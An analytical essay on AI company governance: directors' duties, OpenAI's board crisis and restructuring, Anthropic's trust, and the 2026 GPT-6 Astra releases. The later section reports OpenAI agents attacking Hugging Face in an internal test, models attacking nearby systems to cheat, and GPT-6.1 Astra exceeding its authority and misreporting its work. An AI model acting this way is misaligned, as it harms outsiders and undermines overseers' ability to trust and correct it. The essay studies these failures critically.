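OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, whose profits it capped. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary. The subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and advised investors to view their investments in the spirit of a donation.

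OpenAI's directors therefore owed their loyalty to the non-profit and its mission, not to the company's success, and investors had no vote in choosing them. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, whoever built it.

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. The other two members were Altman himself and Brockman, who chaired the board. The four also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

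The directors gave no example of what Altman had concealed, either in the board's statement or when staff and executives pressed them. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. They also claimed in the letter that the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever signed too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the removal. Many of the signatories had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

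On 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

### The directors' account and the outside review

Toner gave her fullest account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied. By her account, the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She said he had also repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that after she published a paper comparing OpenAI's caution unfavourably with a rival's, he lied to other directors to try to get her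 off the board. That month, she and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experience showed AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves.

Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said most of the memo's supporting material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that the board had rushed the process.

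Altman said that he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* that they had found him forthcoming, and that ChatGPT was a research project based on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

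WilmerHale's review contradicts Toner less than OpenAI's new directors suggested, because she also said that the board had stopped believing Altman. But a board that exists to oversee safety has a safety concern if it can't trust what the chief executive says about safety processes, even when no particular product worries anyone. OpenAI has not published the full review, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale dealt with the allegation about safety processes.

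### What a chief executive must tell a board

Delaware law treats senior officers, like directors, as fiduciaries. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that fiduciary duties arise when someone undertakes to act for a person who relies on that undertaking and cannot adequately protect themselves. He lists duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and applies them to AI developers' obligations to their users. The reason for candour is at least as strong in a boardroom, because a board can't supervise an executive who chooses which facts it sees.

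In 2020, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder claim to proceed against John Haley, chief executive of the consultancy Towers Watson. Haley had negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal that would have greatly increased his pay at the merged company. The court asked whether the information would have been important to directors in making their decision, so Haley could not rely on his own view that it was unimportant.

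On that test, what a chief executive must disclose depends on the board's purpose. A board concerned only with profit might not need advance notice of a research preview. But OpenAI's board was responsible for how the company introduced AI to the public, and ChatGPT was a new way of doing so, even if the underlying model was not new. The launch is still the weakest of Toner's examples, because few people at OpenAI expected it to matter much. The allegation about safety processes is far more serious. If it is true, Altman broke both his duty as an executive and the ordinary duty not to deceive, and nothing about a chief executive's role could excuse him.

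### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the organisation and its purpose rather than for themselves, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. In 1985, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without having seen the agreement. The state's legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for failures of care, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

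When someone challenges a board's decision, courts start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the challenger rebuts this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence, the court will not ask whether the decision was wise. Courts defer because judges know less about the business than directors do and see the result with hindsight, and because directors who feared being sued over every mistake would take too few risks.

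The business judgment rule gives directors legal latitude by requiring a judge to set aside her own view of whether a decision, such as dismissing Altman, was a good idea. The directors themselves still had to have a view on that question and good grounds for it. WilmerHale's finding that the board acted within its discretion therefore doesn't show that it acted well.

On the duty of loyalty, the four directors have a good defence. They were right that they could disregard investors' losses in themselves, since investors had agreed to put the mission first. But they still had to consider how the company's collapse would affect the mission. Most of OpenAI's researchers would have gone to Microsoft, where no non-profit board could have blocked their releases.

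The directors' main failing was a lack of care. Toner later explained that they told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. That was a reasonable ground for secrecy before the vote, and the following days showed how much influence he had, but it does not justify their silence afterwards. As a matter of ordinary morality, they owed some explanation to the hundreds of people whose work they had upended. Their role also required one, because they needed those people to stay. They may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them, but they could have described at least one incident without naming anyone.

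### The duty of oversight

Directors can also breach their duties by failing to find out what is happening. The leading case, decided in Delaware in 1996, concerned Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over claims including illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. The state's Supreme Court later settled on two ways to breach the duty:

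- The directors make no good-faith effort to set up any system for reporting and control.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

Both cases require that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The breach is therefore one of loyalty, and a company cannot exempt directors from damages for it. Allen called this kind of claim possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

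*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim against directors for failing to oversee a company can survive a motion to dismiss. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The shareholder who sued alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report problems. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board needed its own system for overseeing food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

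In January 2023, the judge Travis Laster ruled that corporate officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the defendant was David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Unlike directors, officers usually have to watch only their own areas, but they must report serious warning signs there to their superiors or the board. The ruling did not decide whether Fairhurst had broken that duty.

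Safety is plausibly as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that received no regular reports on its models' dangerous abilities would be in a weak position, and so would a head of safety who kept an alarming test result from the board. But the duty of oversight might not cover a lawful release that turned out badly. Delaware courts apply it mainly to breaches of law, and in 2009 one refused to use it against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages. California's SB 53 narrows this gap by penalising large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks, which makes some safety failures breaches of law.

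These rulings help explain why OpenAI's board could not carry on as before in 2023. Directors who believe that their main source of information is unreliable have to act. But the board had options short of immediate dismissal, such as hiring independent lawyers, asking the safety staff to report to it directly, or suspending Altman during an inquiry.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

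Most large American companies are ordinary corporations, whose directors pursue the interests of the company and its shareholders. Since 2013, Delaware has also allowed public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The statute follows Luban's balancing model. It permits directors to give up some profit for the public's sake but sets no amount, and the business judgment rule protects almost any informed decision about that balance by directors with no conflict of interest.

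Outsiders can do little about the balance the board strikes. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the public benefit. In a private company, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which would make a 2 per cent stake worth about $17 billion. Someone harmed by a product can still sue under other laws, such as negligence law, but not because the board struck the wrong balance.

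### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the non-profit did charitable work in fields such as health care. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the non-profit would remain in control and that its large shareholding would pay for programmes to spread the benefits of AI. Not For Private Gain objected that this was not enough, because directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put the mission first unless its charter requires it.

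The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the company, OpenAI Group. It also holds special Class N shares, which, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, the power to remove them, and a veto over changes to the company's mission. Fortune (2026) therefore confused ownership with control when it described the non-profit as giving up 74 per cent of control. Fortune also reports that OpenAI removed all mention of safety from the mission statement in its tax filings. This does not change the directors' duties, because the memorandum defines the mission by reference to the non-profit's certificate of incorporation.

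The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee must have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

Directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues, as press reports said. The memorandum describes a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that imposes this rule and forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest" on these issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same condition. Delaware's corporation statute allows this restriction because a certificate can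 modify the board's usual authority to manage the company.

### A filter written into law

The provision is a filter in Russell's sense, applied only to safety and security. It mainly excludes profit, the share price, the directors' own standing and the timetables of business partners. Read literally, the excluded set E contains everything but the mission, which would make the rule almost a shield, but a mission to benefit all of humanity covers most of what ordinary morality would count, including harm to strangers.

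This exclusion is much easier to defend than Linda Keen's, which required her to ignore sick people. Directors are required to ignore money when lives may be at risk, and the people who bear that risk could hardly object. The exclusion also gives directors some of the protection that Davis wanted an engineering code to give engineers, because a director who votes to delay a profitable model can tell angry investors that the certificate required it.

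The attorneys general have not published a definition of "safety and security issues", except to say that they include everything the committee decides. The launch date of a new model is both a safety question and a commercial one, so whoever classifies it largely determines which reasons count. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit may conflict with the mission, such as lobbying. Under the previous structure, the mission came first in all these decisions.

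A director might also treat money as a means to the mission, arguing that a delay would hurt humanity by reducing the revenue that pays for safety research and charity. OpenAI's letter to California shows how natural this reasoning is. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which, as Not For Private Gain points out, could bias even the safety committee towards speed. To have any effect, the rule must exclude such arguments unless the link to safety is specific, such as a patch that the company can't afford without the sale.

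Nearly all the directors sit on both boards, which creates a further difficulty. As Foundation directors they must serve the mission in everything, but as company directors they must usually balance it against profit. They are supposed to always know which position they are acting in, much as Mason told Lund to change hats. California requires annual training on this from the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers. Having different people on each board is a stronger protection. The agreements required a second director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the Foundation board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September that OpenAI had not yet named one, and that the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards.

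Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. He did not say which models or why. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the company. The group is a committed critic, but its concern is fair because part-time directors without their own staff would again depend on what management chose to tell them.

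Delaware's attorney general represents the non-profit's beneficiaries, whom her office identifies as all of humanity. She and California's attorney general can act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, and OpenAI must meet regularly with California's officials. The California agreement gives that state's attorney general 21 days' notice, but no veto, before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

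*Our structure* emphasises that the Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors at any time. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' combined 74 per cent. That proportion would fall if the Foundation's stake shrank.

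### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it choose some of Anthropic's directors at first and a majority over time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
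|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust chooses a majority once its powers are fully in force |
| Separation from the company's board | Nearly all Foundation directors sit on both boards | The trustees are a separate body |
| What directors consider on safety | The mission only | Profit, people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can enforce the arrangement | Two attorneys general | The company and some long-standing shareholders |

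Anthropic's trustees can judge its directors more independently because they are not judging themselves. But the directors they choose have the ordinary duty to balance competing interests, even on safety. OpenAI's directors have a stricter rule but little separation from the people meant to enforce it.

Anthropic has also said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. It defends this as a safeguard for an experiment that might go wrong. But this may leave the trust most vulnerable when its decisions cost shareholders the most. Neither structure has yet faced a public test like the one in November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove a popular chief executive against the wishes of staff and investors.

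### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by building a business on a charity. In March 2025, a federal judge declined to block OpenAI's restructuring but offered an early trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Musk asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and order more than $130 billion repaid to the non-profit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that its mission had not changed, that his gifts came with no promise that it would remain a non-profit, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own company, xAI.

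On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding. The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, explains that under its instructions the jury had to stop if it reached that conclusion. As a result, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose.

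Musk said he would appeal, but Mondaq reported after mid-August that he had not yet formally appealed. He had asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately, but the court had not granted one. Competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

### What a stock-market listing would change

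Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed its plans on 1 June 2026, and AP (2026) reported OpenAI's confidential filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission a week later. OpenAI said it had not decided on timing, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*. It later postponed its listing. On 4 November, Brockman told a conference that OpenAI would probably be ready in 2027, according to a Reuters report cited in UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. Reuters also reported that Anthropic might list by the end of 2026.

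A stock market listing would give the directors new duties of candour to investors, but it would not by itself change whom they serve. OpenAI's mission-only rule would continue unless someone amended the certificate, and Anthropic's directors would still have to balance shareholders' interests with those of the public. Directors sign the document that offers shares to the public, and investors can sue them personally if it is materially misleading, unless the directors investigated with reasonable care. A director who knew of a serious danger in a model could no longer treat it as a purely internal matter if it was important to the company's value.

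A listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, because the minimum holding required to sue falls to 2 per cent of shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Investors could sue because they thought a company too careless or too cautious. OpenAI's directors could answer a claim of excessive caution by citing the mission-only rule, if the decision concerned safety. Anthropic's directors would have to rely on the business judgment rule, which should normally protect them if they were informed and had no conflict of interest.

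Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would remain in force after a stock market listing. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, and nearly all of its members would also be directors of the company selling its stock.

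## GPT-6 Astra and the decision to release a dangerous model

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had just rated as able to break into many well-protected computer systems without human help. On 28 September, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model exceeded its authority in tests and did not always report its own work accurately. OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission in either case, so the public depended on the people who tested the models, the executives who decided whether to release them, and the directors who could have overruled those executives.

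### From warning to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely, while a Critical model could make a new kind possible. OpenAI defines severe harm as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

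OpenAI first warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in part of the training of models meant for release, because of Astra and the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company also required staff to stop the work if its new monitoring system raised an alarm about a serious breach and they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

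OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model scored perfectly on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

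OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It had prepared both for people using Astra to attack others and for Astra taking unauthorised harmful actions. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. In tests that tempted the models to cheat by attacking nearby systems, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. When the release began two days later, OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

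OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning more likely to stay within what people had authorised, but also harder to monitor. The second finding bears on the first because OpenAI learns how well a model behaves partly by monitoring it. A model that is harder to monitor therefore needs to do better in tests for the company to be equally confident in it.

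### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires more than safeguards at release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still promising that update. Its posts about Astra describe many new controls but do not include a Critical standard that an outsider could check the controls against.

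OpenAI can fairly reply that the rule requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one. The company said that new safety and security requirements were in place before it restarted the large training run, and it could add that nobody had established before 1 September that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out. By that practice, the duty to halt began on 7 August. After that date, OpenAI stopped much of its work on Astra but let some continue.

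The partial pause may have been sensible, since the work that continued had to meet the company's strictest controls. But it is a weak precedent, because OpenAI was developing the requirements while deciding which work met them. A rule to halt work until there is a standard protects the public only if someone other than the people waiting to resume can judge whether the standard is good enough.

### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

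Under the Preparedness Framework, staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews both. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and, since the 2025 restructuring, can halt a release that leadership wants.

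The group's independence is doubtful. In the framework's original 2023 version, the chief executive appointed its members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. If that is still the arrangement, the reviewers depend for their positions on the person whose plans they may have to oppose. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not disclose what the group recommended or whether the committee had approved the release. OpenAI's silence does not show whether anyone disagreed. The signed recommendation to launch that NASA's managers received the night before Challenger flew did not mention the engineers' objections.

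Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether safeguards were adequate, and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Requiring two people to agree is better than letting one decide, but the officer, Jared Kaplan, was a co-founder with his own stake in the company's success.

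Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations, mostly technology companies and others responsible for widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. By September, Anthropic was selling a public model alongside a restricted one. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, notes that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations on the same day that OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

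Anthropic had to choose its customers well for Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave many more people access to Astra, so it had to rely more on the model refusing dangerous requests. At a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. This is not an estimate of the real risk, because attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and monitoring behind the refusals. Still, the possibility of repeated attempts makes restricting access to the model the safer choice while those other layers are new. The drawbacks are that people without access lose a useful product and that a private company decides who gets a head start in defending themselves.

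### Whether reviewers should consider only safety

One proposal is that a safety reviewer should weigh only safety while the chief executive weighs everything. The proposal is right about the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer believes a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster but reports 1 per cent because the company badly needs the launch. The chief executive then weighs that 1 per cent against the revenue from the launch, unaware that this counts the revenue twice.

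Under the filtering model, revenue and launch dates belong in the reviewer's excluded set E, much as the isotope shortage did for Linda Keen at Chalk River. OpenAI's framework separates the roles less cleanly, because it calls for the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is harmless when two safeguards would work equally well and one is less disruptive, but it would do damage if a reviewer let the disruption from a safeguard affect her judgment of whether the model was safe without it.

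Astra can also help defenders repair flaws, so delaying its release could leave hospitals and power companies exposed for longer. A reviewer judging "safety alone" should count this benefit of release because it concerns the same harm she is trying to prevent, but she should report it separately from the risk. She should leave out other kinds of benefits, such as the boom in entrepreneurship and economic growth that Sam Altman predicted when Astra came out.

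The reviewer may leave considerations out only if someone else weighs them alongside her findings. If leadership rejects her recommendation and the board's committee never hears of it, nobody independent has weighed the danger, and she should go to the committee herself. The NSPE code requires much the same of engineers whose managers overrule them on safety.

### Whose losses the chief executive counts

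The other half of the proposal, that the chief executive weighs everything, is harder to defend, because a company's usual calculation leaves out most of a very large harm. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion from releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm. The company can lose at most $100 billion, because losing that much would bankrupt it.

| | The company | Society |
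|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Loss if the harm happens | $100 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Expected loss (1 per cent of that) | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected result | $1 billion gain | $8 billion loss |

Let G be the gain, p the probability of the harm, H its full size, and L the most the company can lose. The company gains on average if G is greater than p × L, and society gains on average if G is greater than p × H. With these figures, the release benefits the company on average if the risk is below 2 per cent, but benefits society only if it is below 0.2 per cent. If the risk is between the two, an honest chief executive with accurate figures who thinks only of the company will release a model that does more harm than good on average.

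Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court cannot collect more than a defendant owns. The example simplifies by treating the company's revenue as society's whole gain. The actual gain may be larger, if users get more out of the model than they pay for it, or smaller, if the company is taking sales from a rival. But at a 1 per cent risk, the total benefit would have to be more than five times the revenue to justify the release.

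So a chief executive may weigh everything only if that includes the full harm to other people. Her position doesn't permit her to use L instead of H, because L leaves out the harm to people the company could never compensate. Applbaum's requirement of a reason that the victim could accept rules out using L. OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety, which should push the board towards H. But the directors depend on management for the estimate, so a careful committee would ask which figure management had used.

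The probability is an even bigger problem, because nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of something that has never happened, and in the example the right decision depends on whether the risk is above or below 0.2 per cent. OpenAI leaves it to the Safety Advisory Group to judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" small. Its Frontier Governance Framework refers to acceptable levels of risk but sets no probability. A number might seem more precise than it is, but without one, outsiders can't tell whether the company accepted a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

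### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. However, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less prone to "model laziness", the company's term for giving up on hard tasks. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. The persistence that makes a model finish a difficult job could plausibly also make it more likely to ignore a limit that stands in the way.

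The decision shows that poor test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, even on the eve of its annual developer conference. It is weaker evidence of how the company treats dangers to outsiders. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had added two models to that family the week before. GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities mainly endanger people who are not customers, and on that risk the company's interests and the public's are further apart.

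OpenAI explained the cancellation mainly through statements to reporters. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not identify them. Developers publish detailed safety reports when they release a model, so outsiders learn least about the models that fail, even though those results would show most clearly what a developer considers too unsafe to release.

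According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain also said that OpenAI wants development inside the company to be safe too, but has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users. A higher bar for release made sense when an unreleased model could hurt hardly anyone. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and Hugging Face had not agreed to any risk. For a model with Critical abilities, people outside the company need about as much protection during testing as after release.

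### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI has long defended its releases as part of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and correcting the faults that use reveals. Laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will do with a model. Gradual releases also give schools, employers and security teams time to adapt to each improvement before the next, and let developers learn from mistakes with weaker models, where they do less harm. Some risks are hard to study without releasing a model. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that monitoring after release may work better against political influence campaigns than testing beforehand.

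David Robinson came to believe this approach had become too dangerous. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 frontier launches. He resigned and explained why in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in *The Atlantic* in early October 2026. The Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his view that the company, sprinting from launch to launch, "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". According to NDTV Profit, his main argument is that iterative deployment builds in periodic failures, which become more serious as the systems become more capable.

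Robinson wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields, and to run their laboratories like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. According to Mint, he traced the problem to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

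In a Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that in an incident after the Hugging Face attack, a person stopped the training run two and a half hours after the monitoring system raised an alarm. OpenAI had promised in August that staff would normally pause such work if they could not explain an alarm within 30 minutes. The retelling is dramatic in tone, so its details need care, but if this detail is right, it strongly supports him. An aviation or nuclear safety specialist would look for a missed deadline of this kind, because a safeguard that depends on quick human action has to work when people are tired or busy.

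OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. The August pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra support the claim about pausing and holding back. Robinson disputes the claim that OpenAI can safely manage its models, and OpenAI's own account of the summer is evidence against it, since the company strengthened several controls only after its agents had attacked someone.

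In posts that appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, others who know OpenAI well disagreed about how much blame iterative deployment deserves. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at the company, regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thought developers should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objected to releasing products with known flaws in a way that speeds up shipping without speeding up learning.

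An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told Brundage that he had nothing to regret. Roon argued that iterative deployment had been "a massive success", and that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the world will have learned that through iterative deployment. This is partly right, because a company that had kept every model secret would have left the public with much less idea of what was coming. But the summer's clearest warning, the attack on Hugging Face, came from an internal test, so it can't be used to justify releasing products to the public.

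Brundage's distinction gives the best test of a particular release. Releasing a model in order to learn is defensible if the company has no safer way to find out what it needs to know, if it can detect and correct a failure quickly, and if a failure would be small enough to recover from. ChatGPT in 2022 met these conditions reasonably well. A Critical model can hardly meet the last condition, because OpenAI tracks a danger under its Preparedness Framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could correct such harm in the next version. OpenAI also acknowledges in the framework that new kinds of severe harm may call for strong safeguards before anyone has suffered them.

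This does not rule out releasing a Critical model in stages. Giving Astra's strongest cyber functions to a few testers first is a form of iterative deployment, and it is much better than giving them to everybody and watching what happens. But the developer should bear the burden of proof. A developer that relies on finding faults after release shifts that burden to everyone who might be harmed, because the faults come to light only after somebody has suffered from them. Thiokol's managers similarly shifted the burden of proof to their engineers.

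Robinson's proposals also have a weakness. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power work with machines whose physics they understand, while Robinson himself says alignment is an unsolved scientific problem. Experts from those fields could improve how a laboratory responds to alarms, but they couldn't tell it how to make a model trustworthy. If Robinson is right about the science, hiring them is not enough, and his second demand means stopping well short of the next big advance until the research is done. Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about OpenAI but thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for systems much more intelligent than people.

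### What the author of a system card owes its readers

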